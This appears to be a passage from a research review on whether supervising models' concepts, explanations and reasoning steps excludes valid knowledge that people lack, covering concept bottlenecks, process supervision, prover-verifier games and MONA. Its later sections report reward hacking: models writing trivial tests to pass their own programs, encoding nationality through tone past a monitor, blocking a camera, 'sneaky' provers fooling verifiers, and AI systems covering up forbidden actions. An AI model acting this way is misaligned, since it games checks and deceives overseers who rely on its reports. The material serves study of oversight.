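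The variables that improved the predictions were ordinary entries in a patient's record, such as drugs, procedures and locations in the hospital. Doctors can read all of them, even if nobody had listed them as risk factors. Some could also be shortcuts that depend on the hospital's habits. The infection model's test might not have exposed these, because its data came from a later year at the same hospital, when most of those habits would still hold.

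EYE offers little protection against such shortcuts. It removes a shortcut only if known factors can supply the same information, and in the earlier worked example they could not. There, EYE would shrink the weights on the shortcut S and the valid feature V in the same proportion, so S would still have four times the weight of V. EYE failed in the same way in Hong and colleagues' simulations when shortcuts were correlated with unknown concepts.

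### Predicting only through named concepts

EYE doesn't carry over directly to images, because a weight on a pixel means little to people. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) puts the human knowledge inside the network instead. One part, g, takes an image x and predicts a short list of concepts that people have named, such as "bone spurs" or "wing colour". A second part, f, predicts the answer from that list alone, so the whole model is f(g(x)).

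There are three ways to train it. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values supplied by annotators. In sequential training, f learns from the values g predicts once g is trained. Joint training adjusts f and g at the same time to lower the prediction loss plus λ times the error on the concepts.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy when models used ten concepts to predict radiologists' arthritis grades from knee X-rays. The typical error was 0.42 grades for a jointly trained bottleneck model and 0.44 for an ordinary network. A bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. The bottleneck did reduce accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species, where models used 112 concepts. The ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the photographs, compared with 19.9% for joint training and 24.0% for independent training.

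The knee result depends heavily on the choice of label. Radiologists assign the grade from features such as bone spurs and the width of the joint space, so the concepts contain almost all the information used to assign it. If the task were to predict patients' pain, a bottleneck limited to the features radiologists record would exclude the further evidence that the pain network detected in X-rays from the same study.

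The bottleneck also keeps out some shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background in training, then reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the joint model 48.2%. The bottleneck helped because many species share a concept such as black wings, so no single background goes with it. But the joint model's error was still far above its 19.9% on normal photographs. Its error on the concepts themselves rose from about 3% to 7%, so the shortcut seems to have entered through g, which predicts the concepts from the image. As Koh and colleagues point out, an arbitrary list of concepts shouldn't be expected to make a model more robust.

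The people who build such a model need to know every concept that matters and label the training images for each one, which is much more than EYE's list requires.

### An added path for what has no name

Koh and colleagues suggested that a model with an incomplete list of concepts could have a second path from the image to the answer, and several groups have since built such models. The second path lets the model favour the named concepts without being restricted to them, at least if training makes it use those concepts first.

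To test how much accuracy this recovers, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026) hid most of the concepts. They kept 22 of the 112 for birds and 9 of the 85 for a dataset of 50 kinds of animal. Their added path was 20 yes-or-no values with no specified meaning. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
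|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 64.8 | 92.5 |
| Named concepts only | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| Named concepts and added path | 68.2 | 91.8 |
| Simple classifier given the true concept values | 84.9 | 76.2 |

With the full lists, the model limited to named concepts had done about as well as the ordinary network. The last row helps check where the recovered accuracy comes from. For animals, the model with an added path beat a classifier that knew the true value of all nine concepts, so it must have used information that those concepts did not contain.

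This result is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence about suppressed knowledge. The hidden concepts stood in for features that people don't recognise, but people had named all of them and could see them in the photographs. The test photographs also resembled the training ones. If the background helped to identify a species, the added path could carry information about the background too, and the resulting gain would appear in the table as recovered accuracy.

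The path has another drawback. People value bottleneck models partly because they can correct the models' concepts. A radiologist who sees that a "bone spur" is only a mark on the film can change that concept, and f will recompute the answer. Koh and colleagues warned that an added path may carry its own version of the same concept, which the correction doesn't change. Marcou and colleagues saw an extreme case when they widened the path from 20 values to 500. Correcting the named concepts then barely changed accuracy, because the answer depended mostly on the path.

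They used two remedies. One was to model how the unnamed values vary together with the concepts, so that correcting a concept also shifts the values related to it. For a single concept c and an unnamed value r, the shift is

new r = old r + [cov(c, r) / var(c)] × (corrected c − predicted c)

The other was an extra training term that measures the prediction error when all the predicted concepts are replaced with their true values. This term rewards the model for using corrections, and with it the model stayed responsive to them even with the wide path. On the birds, accuracy passed 90% once all 22 concepts were correct, which is higher than with the true concepts alone.

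A model that responds to corrections may still rely on the path where it isn't needed. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured this reliance directly by replacing the path's contents with values that did not depend on the image and counting how often the model's answer stayed the same. Models trained only for accuracy often changed their answers, even on a task where the named concepts were sufficient.

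Debot and Marra then penalised the difference between the predictions with and without the path. Where the concepts were sufficient, models with a flexible final stage stopped using the path and stayed accurate. Where the concepts were insufficient, developers could choose how much accuracy to give up. In one test, models judged from other attributes whether a face was young. Accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it, and the largest weights moved from unnamed values to concepts such as grey hair. This method is close to what EYE does for hospital records and, like EYE, it penalises valid unnamed features and unnamed shortcuts at the same rate.

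A model that uses the path hasn't necessarily found a new feature, either. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two named concepts is present. A final stage that can only add up weighted concepts can't express this rule, so the model will compute the combination elsewhere and send it through the path. People would recognise both concepts but might never have thought of combining them this way.

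*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes an earlier design with an explicit order of preference. Training first gets as much accuracy as it can from the named concepts, then freezes that part and learns new concepts to supply what is missing. According to Marcou and colleagues, the method then tries to match what it has learned to concepts people can understand. That gives an expert something to examine, but they could name a side marker just as easily as a sign of disease.

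### Leakage through the named concepts

Unnamed information can also get through without an added path. Suppose a network gives a probability for "black wings". Both 0.97 and 0.99 mean yes, but joint training could lead g to output 0.97 for crows and 0.99 for blackbirds, and f could then tell the species apart from the second decimal. Researchers call this leakage. In formal terms, the model's value for a concept, Ĉ, carries more information about the label Y than the true concept C does:

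I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Rounding each concept to yes or no blocks this route, and the model limited to named concepts in Marcou and colleagues' table did that. Leakage may partly explain why joint training did better on birds than independent training, which never gives f a chance to learn such a code.

Because of leakage, a list of concepts can look like a complete account of the model's reasons when it isn't. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used attribution methods to show that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Koh and colleagues saw a related failure on the knee X-rays when they gave the concepts little weight in joint training. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones then made the model's grade slightly less accurate.

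Most researchers in this area want to eliminate leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some of it is necessary because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. On the birds with 22 concepts, a model with 500 unnamed values reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well and used them similarly. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights were the same in both models, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the model without leakage. This similarity depended on the extra training term that Marcou and colleagues later adopted. Without it, the overlap was 2.0.

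Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The information about each concept must stay in a known place, so that people can correct it. And the unnamed part R must supply what the concepts leave out:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Once the concepts are known, R should be as informative about the label as the whole image X. A valid feature that nobody has recognised satisfies this condition, and so does any shortcut that predicts the label in the training data. "Benign" here means only accurate and correctable, so the unnamed information may not predict the label at another hospital. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a problem for deep networks in general. That is fair in a defence of leakage, but shortcuts are the main problem for anyone deciding whether to let unrecognised evidence through, and a path that admits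 everything useful does nothing to solve it.

### Choosing among rules that nobody wrote

In all these designs, people state their knowledge before training. Ross and colleagues also proposed a procedure in which people judge afterwards. It trains a series of models, each of which has to find a different way to the answer:

1. Train a model on labels alone.
2. Mark the parts of each input where the model's gradient is large, for instance at least 67% of the largest gradient.
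3. Train a new model with a gradient penalty on the marked parts.
4. Add the new model's large gradients to the marks and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

An expert then examines the models and chooses the one with the best reasons. The expert doesn't have to think of those reasons in advance and can start with the examples where the models disagree.

The procedure can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected. On the tiny coloured images, where two rules worked, the first model used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third, with no rule left to use, did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the accuracy of a network trained without decoys, though nobody had marked the grey squares. On the breast cancer records with flower measurements mixed in, later models did worse on the training data but better on the test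 data.

The results were less clear-cut on two other datasets. The last model in the Decoy MNIST series relied on the grey squares again for some images. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the models relied on different words and mostly kept their training accuracy, but their test accuracy was unstable.

When models are trained in a series, each has to avoid what the earlier ones used. An unrecognised valid feature has a better chance of being used this way than under a penalty on everything outside a rationale, because one of the models may be built around it. But the series tends to split up evidence that would work best together. If the first model relies on heart size and a faint lung texture, the second can't use either. The procedure also separates features by their location in the image. Traces of a hospital can cover most of a chest X-ray, so every model in the series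 could use the same trace from a different region.

The last step brings back the original problem, because an expert who chooses the most sensible explanation will tend to reject a model built on an unfamiliar feature. Developers could instead choose the model by its accuracy at several new hospitals. The series would then supply candidates for the tests in the previous section, which is probably its best use.

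### Teaching a model which things are alike

People can also pass on knowledge without giving reasons. For example, they can pick the odd one out of three pictures, and their choices show which things they consider similar. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used such judgements to adjust networks already trained on large image collections (*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025).

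Human judgements are expensive, so they first fitted one large network to an existing set of them and let this "teacher" judge many more triplets of pictures. They then trained other networks, the students, to agree with the teacher:

loss = disagreement with the teacher about similarity + λ‖θ* − θ‖²

The second term keeps a student's parameters θ close to θ*, their values before this training, to protect the fine distinctions the network has already learned.

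Before the training, one network placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards it placed them near other animals. When the students had to learn new classes from one labelled picture each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. It also improved in every test where the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of a class, and by up to 9.5 points on photographs chosen because they fool networks but not people. One would expect these gains if human similarity steers a network away from shortcuts such as backgrounds.

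Other results depend more on the task. In *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?* (2024), Sundaram, Fu and colleagues trained networks on people's judgements of how similar images look. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that the adjusted networks were better at counting objects, finding pictures of a particular object and dividing images into parts. But *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), which reviews this line of work, notes that matching human similarity judgements may make networks worse at classification, and that the effect depends on whether the training targets broad or fine distinctions.

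The effect also depends on how strictly training imposes human similarity judgments. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) compared a transformation that only maximised agreement with people with one that also preserved which images a network already represented as close neighbours. The second agreed with people only slightly less, and it did better at learning from a few examples and spotting anomalies. The first made networks worse at such tasks, according to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*. Forcing a network to match human similarity judgments exactly therefore seems to destroy useful information, and a looser match provides most of the benefit.

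None of these studies tested whether a valid feature that people can't see survives. Their tasks used photographs that people can classify by eye, where human judgements of similarity are a good guide. They could be a worse guide for medical images. If two X-rays look alike to a radiologist but only one contains a faint texture caused by disease, training on the radiologist's judgement pushes the network to represent them more similarly. The term that protects the original parameters counteracts this, but it preserves a scanner's noise pattern equally well. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is flawed and that perfect agreement with it may not always be desirable.

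## Does supervising the reasoning of language models limit what they can do?

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, so people can read and judge it. Training that rewards only the steps people accept may keep a model from reasoning badly, but it may also discourage good steps that people don't recognise as good.

### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

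Outcome supervision rewards a model for its final answer, whatever steps led to it. Process supervision rewards each step that a person or a trained grader accepts. The grader is usually another language model, and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines one for each kind of supervision. For a question q and a solution x, an outcome grader estimates the probability that the final answer is correct:

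p = ORM(q, x)

A process grader estimates the probability that step t is correct, given the question and the steps before it:

pₜ = PRM(q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Suppose a model is asked what remainder 3¹⁰⁰ leaves when divided by 101. It answers in a single step that the remainder is 1 because 101 is prime and doesn't divide 3. This is correct by Fermat's little theorem. But an annotator who doesn't know the theorem sees no supporting calculation, can't easily check the answer by hand because 3¹⁰⁰ has 48 digits, and marks the step wrong.

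Now suppose another model writes that an odd number raised to an even power always leaves a remainder of 1. That rule is false, since 3² leaves a remainder of 9, but it gives the right answer here. Outcome supervision rewards both solutions. If the annotator spots the false rule, process supervision rejects both, although only one contains an error. The theorem is like a valid feature that people don't recognise, and the false rule is like a shortcut.

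### The first comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. For outcome supervision, they had a language model write 96 solutions to each training problem, then trained it on those that reached the right answer. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate solutions written by people. In some versions they also trained a grader, either on final answers or on people's judgements of 9,856 individual steps.

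In the tests, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers either took the most common answer or let a grader choose. The last column of the table counts only problems where the final answer was right.

| Training | Wrong answer (%) | Right answer, faulty step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Right answers only, answer grader chooses | 16.6 | 12.4 |
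| Human solutions, answer grader chooses | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Answer grader gives rewards and chooses | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human solutions, then step grader gives rewards and chooses | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Outcome and process supervision produced correct answers about equally often, and outcome supervision required far less annotation. But when models rewarded only for answers got the right answer, their reasoning more often contained a faulty step. One model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" in a solution that gave the right number of face masks. The figures for faulty steps are rough because raters often disagreed. The 12.4% in the table would be 2.1% if both raters had to find an error, and 22.8% if one was enough.

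The answer grader was trained only on whether final answers were right. Surprisingly, its scores agreed with people's judgements of the steps more often (85%) than with the correctness of the final answer (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a good step is easier than working out the answer. They caution that the result may be specific to maths, where a faulty step rarely leads to the right answer.

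Process supervision didn't limit these models, but an annotator can understand almost every valid step in grade-school maths. Uesato and colleagues give chip design as a harder case. Anyone can reward a layout for using little power and space, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. They trained a version of GPT-4 as a process grader, which grades each step, using about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions. For each of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, the grader picked the solution it rated highest out of many, and its pick was right 78.2% of the time. On recent exams in maths, physics and chemistry, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome grader and 61.3% for the most common answer. The two graders were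 trained on different data, but the process grader also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both on the same solutions.

The labelling rules allowed a correct step to count as wrong. Annotators had to mark a step negative unless it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, so they could reject the step from Fermat's theorem even if they suspected it was right. A single rejection also lowers a solution's score sharply, because the score is the product of the probabilities for its steps. Five steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.77. If one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.16.

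Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues describe their result as a negative alignment tax because process supervision improved performance. But they used their grader only to choose among solutions that a fixed model had already written. They did not train that model on the grader's scores, so the experiment can't show whether such training would steer a model away from unfamiliar methods.

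The grader regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the model solved in only a few per cent of its attempts. This is mildly reassuring, because it means the grader was not simply favouring common answers. However, a solution that is rare for a model may still be familiar to people.

### Step labels without people

Human labels for steps are expensive, and researchers have since found other sources. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes how they automated the labelling and extended step grading to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. Researchers often can't tell whether a single action was correct, so they estimate this from the task's outcome.

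The same idea works for maths. A program can finish a solution many times from a given step and count how often the final answer is right. The step from Fermat's theorem would score perfectly whether or not any annotator knew the theorem, but so would the step that uses the false rule about odd numbers. Labelling steps this way gives credit to unfamiliar steps, but like outcome supervision, it also gives credit to false steps that lead to right answers.

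Other researchers train step graders with formal verification tools, which are programs that check whether a step follows logically. Such a tool would accept the theorem and reject the false rule. This kind of process supervision rewards valid steps rather than familiar ones, which removes most of the risk of excluding knowledge that people lack. But it requires steps that a program can check, and these are much easier to write in mathematics than in medicine.

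A model can also get better at checking steps without any labels for steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to examine a solution in writing and then predict whether its final answer is right. The reward depends only on that prediction, but the model also gets better at judging individual steps. This extends what Uesato and colleagues saw in their answer grader.

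Learned graders still have serious weaknesses. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that they help identify which steps deserve credit, but that a model rewarded mainly by a learned grader can exploit the grader's errors without reasoning any better. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), step graders typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. On hard problems, a valid step is also more likely to be one that annotators have never seen.

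### DeepSeek's R1 models

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the strongest case against using human reasoning as a guide. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers hypothesise that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration", so they trained a model, R1-Zero, with no human examples of reasoning at this stage of its training. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the model put its reasoning and answer in the required places. They avoided learned graders of any kind because models tend to exploit them in long training runs and retraining the graders takes a lot of compute.

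For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions. Training made a solution more or less likely according to its advantage, which compares its reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If four of the 16 solutions are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The formula doesn't depend on how a solution reached its answer. During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for US high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

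R1-Zero's training resembles that of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from results rather than human moves, but R1-Zero started from a base model already trained on a large amount of human mathematics and code. The methods it developed were also recognisably human, such as checking its work, trying alternatives and going back over mistakes. It came to use words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often as at the start of training.

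DeepSeek's researchers give a more specific reason for avoiding human examples. They say written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that went into them. In that case, imitation would hold a model back because the examples are incomplete, much as the rationales in some reading tasks left out relevant words. People know how to check their work, so the model would not be losing knowledge that humans lack.

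R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make a more readable model, R1, the researchers returned to the base model and trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. They then used reinforcement learning (training from rewards), followed by another round of examples and another round of reinforcement learning. The table shows percentage accuracy at several stages. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

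| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After first rewards | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME, while a model trained on examples of readable reasoning scored 59.0%. The gap can't be attributed to readable reasoning alone, because the second model had not yet had the reinforcement learning that made R1-Zero strong. DeepSeek's researchers attribute the lower score to the small number of examples.

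The finished R1, which is a fairer comparison, did worse than R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA Diamond, slightly better on AIME and much better at programming. But R1 also had more varied training data and rewards for being helpful, so we can't isolate the effect of human reasoning patterns from the table, and the hypothesis remains plausible but untested.

The researchers did test one requirement separately. They added a reward for reasoning in a single language:

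language reward = words in the target language / all words

A chain of thought with 900 of its 1,000 words in the target language earns a reward of 0.9. The researchers trained a smaller model with 7 billion parameters with and without this reward. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward made the reasoning more readable by keeping its language consistent, while performance was about the same in maths and slightly worse in coding. The reward concerned only the language of the reasoning, and a rule about which steps are acceptable could reduce performance more.

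### Training for solutions that others can check

Rewarding a model only for right answers can make its solutions hard to follow, even in easy maths. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school problems. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers stayed right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Grade-school maths hardly requires methods beyond human understanding, so the solutions probably became unreadable because nothing in training rewarded clarity.

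To keep the solutions readable, the researchers trained two models against each other. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions. The smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. The training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the prover's earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong ones that do.
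3. The new solutions go into the verifier's next training set, which makes it harder to fool.

The exact reward matters for the question of lost knowledge. Let s be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch of solutions. In the helpful role, the reward is

- s, if the solution is right and s is above zero
- −s, if the solution is wrong and s is above zero
- −1, if s is zero or below, whether the solution is right or wrong.

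A correct solution that the verifier scores as unconvincing therefore earns −1, while a wrong solution with s = 0.5 earns −0.5. This is the same problem as with the unfamiliar step, except that a small model replaces the annotator. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier then did not become steadily harder to fool.

By the end of training, the helpful prover was considerably more accurate than at the start, and people could still judge its solutions just as well. But it was less accurate than the model rewarded only for right answers. The researchers call this difference a legibility tax.

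Training for readability may not account for all of the lost accuracy. The same network was trained to give both correct solutions and convincing wrong ones, and its accuracy in the first role fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it was also learning the second. The results also depended on the size of the verifier. When it was the same size as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and when it was 10,000 times smaller, they were neither accurate nor readable.

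Kirchner and colleagues also think their experiment may overstate how much accuracy models lose when their proofs must be readable, because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggest letting one model reason in whatever way works best and training a second to turn the result into a readable proof. They did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy it would recover. Rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable can also make it less informative.

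### Training on written explanations

A model can also learn from explanations that people wrote for the right answers. If these explanations contain human reasons, training on them might reduce the model's reliance on shortcuts. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this on six language models with 140 million to 774 million parameters, all tiny by current standards.

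One task was again to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In the training data, words such as "sleeping" and "cat" are associated with contradiction, so a model can do well by spotting them. The researchers made a hard test set in which such cues point to the wrong answer. They compared models trained on labels alone with models that also learned to write the human explanation after the label.

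Explanations often helped when there was little training data, but with more data they tended to increase reliance on the shortcuts. For the smallest model, BART-base, they raised accuracy on the hard set by 1.4 points with 1,000 training examples but lowered it by 2.8 points with 100,000. Results varied between models and were less consistent on a second task, answering commonsense questions. Larger versions of the same model usually benefited more, so the losses may not carry over to current models.

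The content of the explanations mattered, unlike in some of the experiments with randomly highlighted words. Alexis Ross and colleagues trained a larger version of BART on 1,000 examples with the explanations shuffled, so that each was paired with an example it didn't describe. Real explanations raised accuracy on the hard set by 2.0 points, and shuffled ones lowered it by 2.5. On the commonsense questions, explanations of why the right answer was right raised overall accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1.

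These models wrote the answer before the explanation, so the explanation could affect the answer only indirectly, by changing the models' parameters during training. An explanation written before the answer can also affect it directly, because a model generates each word based on the words before it.

*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) compared explaining first with answering first in two models that answer questions about images. In one task, the model judges whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Qwen-VL's F1 on contradictions was 79.2% when it explained first and 52.1% when it answered first, and the two orders gave the same answer for only 58.1% of those images.

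The researchers then trained the model on explanations in both orders. F1 rose to 87.4% with the explanation first and 88.4% with the answer first, and the answers from the two orders agreed 93.5% of the time. On questions that require general knowledge, where people wrote the explanations, the same kind of training improved agreement but barely changed Qwen-VL's accuracy. Liang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on answers alone, so training on the answers may account for much of the gain on contradictions.

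They argue that if an explanation reflects a model's reasoning, it should matter little whether it comes before or after the answer, and that a large difference shows the explanation doesn't produce the answer. It is at least as plausible that a large difference shows the explanation does produce the answer. If a model needs its written steps to work out the answer, making it answer first should hurt performance, as it did for Qwen-VL before training. On this reading, training may have taught the model to find the answer without the steps.

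Agreement between the orders is weak evidence in any case. The other model, LLaVA, had to choose which of two images matched a caption. In one version of the task, it gave the same answer in both orders 98.7% of the time but was right only 0.8%, probably because it nearly always chose the first image.

### How written steps differ from attributions

People who supervise a model's written steps can reject valid reasoning by mistake, which is also the main risk of an attribution penalty. A model may also satisfy the supervision without changing what its answer depends on, as models did with penalties on a single layer's attention. Uesato and colleagues point out that written steps need not represent a model's internal reasoning, because most of the computation happens inside the network.

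Unlike a heat map, a language model's written steps can be part of the computation that produces its answer. If the model uses those steps, changing them can make the answer better or worse. A penalty on attributions has to change the model indirectly, through its parameters. Supervising steps may therefore be more effective than penalising attributions at removing both bad reasoning and good reasoning that nobody recognises.

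Restricting the steps need not restrict the conclusions, however. The annotator who rejected Fermat's theorem could check the following remainders after division by 101:

| Power of 3 | How to get it | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 3⁵ | 243 − 202 | 41 |
| 3¹⁰ | 41² = 1,681 | 65 |
| 3²⁰ | 65² = 4,225 | 84 |
| 3²⁵ | 84 × 41 = 3,444 | 10 |
| 3⁵⁰ | 10² | 100 |
| 3¹⁰⁰ | 100² = 10,000 | 1 |

A solution that avoids a theorem can reach the same answer, with added length as the only loss. But a model restricted to the area inside a radiologist's outline of the heart can't recover evidence in the chest wall by reasoning more about the heart.

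A model may need an unfamiliar idea to find an answer, even if it can later justify that answer in ordinary steps. This is a reason to separate the search for an answer from the readable proof of it, as Kirchner and colleagues suggest. They also acknowledge that some judgements are hard to justify in words. People easily recognise a face, for example, but struggle to explain how they know whose it is. A model that detects disease from a faint lung texture could name the texture as its reason, but a radiologist who can't see the texture couldn't check that step by reading it.

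## What follows for overseeing systems more competent than their overseers

A radiologist who rejects every step of a model's reasoning that she can't check limits the model to what she can already justify, but to accept such a step she needs some other reason to trust it. Anyone overseeing a more competent system faces the same dilemma, and it gets worse as the gap in competence widens, because more of the system's good reasons will be unfamiliar to the overseer.

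An overseer may know the stakes of accepting a system's unfamiliar recommendations but can't estimate what share are correct by inspecting reasons they don't understand. The decision to accept them depends on both. Suppose a correct recommendation gains 1 unit and a wrong one loses 20. Accepting them all produces a net gain only if more than 20/21 of them, about 95%, are right. If a wrong one loses only 1 unit, anything above 50% is enough.

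Researchers have responded in several ways. An overseer can accept the limit, check results instead of reasons, try to get the system to report what it knows, or hope that a strong model will generalise correctly from weak supervision. (Teaching people what machines have found, as with the grandmasters, also helps, but only as fast as people can learn.)

### Rewarding only plans an overseer can follow

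Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model a brilliant strategy that nobody understands. It can also teach a reward hack, which is a way to get a high reward that the designers would reject if they understood it. Developers usually deal with reward hacks by changing the reward, but they can do this only if they can detect the hack.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that doesn't depend on detection. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The two kinds of training choose an action at step t to maximise different things:

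ordinary training: rewardₜ + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA: rewardₜ + approvalₜ

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later, and the overseer must give it without seeing the action's results. A model trained on approval can still learn long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight rather than from what worked.

In the simplest of the three MONA experiments, a language model solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, and another model rewarded it if the tests were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for each test the program passed. Nothing rewarded the model for writing tests that covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a poor program that passed them. Its measured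 reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, although both models received the same kinds of reward.

Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, and the program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, giving 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the 0.9 alone, so it gives the model no push towards trivial tests.

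MONA lost nothing of value there, because the strategy it excluded was bad. A second experiment, on loan applications, is closer to the problem of lost information. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's performance fell sharply, which confirms that it relied on nationality.

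The MONA model ignored nationality and scored about as well as a model can without it. That was the intended result, since lenders shouldn't use nationality. But the method would also have blocked a legitimate clue that was unfamiliar to the overseer. If the overseer doesn't know that a detail matters, the reward for the rewriting step gives the model no reason to keep it, however much it would help the later decision.

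Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Their example is "Move 37", which AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because a human overseer would have given it a low approval score.

Overseers can loosen the limit somewhat. They can approve a plan they could never have devised, since judging a plan is usually easier than inventing it, and they can ask the model to explain the plan first. They can also let the model learn from the rewards of the next few steps instead of only the current one. In the third experiment, where a simple program pushed boxes into a hole under a camera, counting rewards from more steps helped when the overseer's foresight was poor. It also made the program more likely to block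 the camera with one box in order to score with both.

An overseer might also delegate approval to a more capable group, such as a research team or the traders in a prediction market. But the traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and bid accordingly without telling anyone why. The hidden signals similarly came back when the researchers based approval on outcomes, by letting a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and using its score as the approval.

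That result means MONA conflicts with the usual way of vetting an unfamiliar feature, which is to check how well it works on new patients. If an overseer feeds those outcomes back into training, the model can again learn in the way that MONA prevents. Using outcomes to decide whether to deploy a finished model is less of a problem, because the model doesn't learn from the decision.

MONA restricts plans more than it restricts evidence. Within a single step, a model could still use a texture nobody can see, as long as the resulting action looks sensible to the overseer. For the same reason, MONA doesn't prevent one-step reward hacks, such as flattering the user or writing a program that contains the expected test answers.

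In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA yet, because the systems of the time were too weak and the stakes too low to justify the loss in performance. That reasoning had weakened by December 2026, when Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions.

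### Checking results without following the reasons

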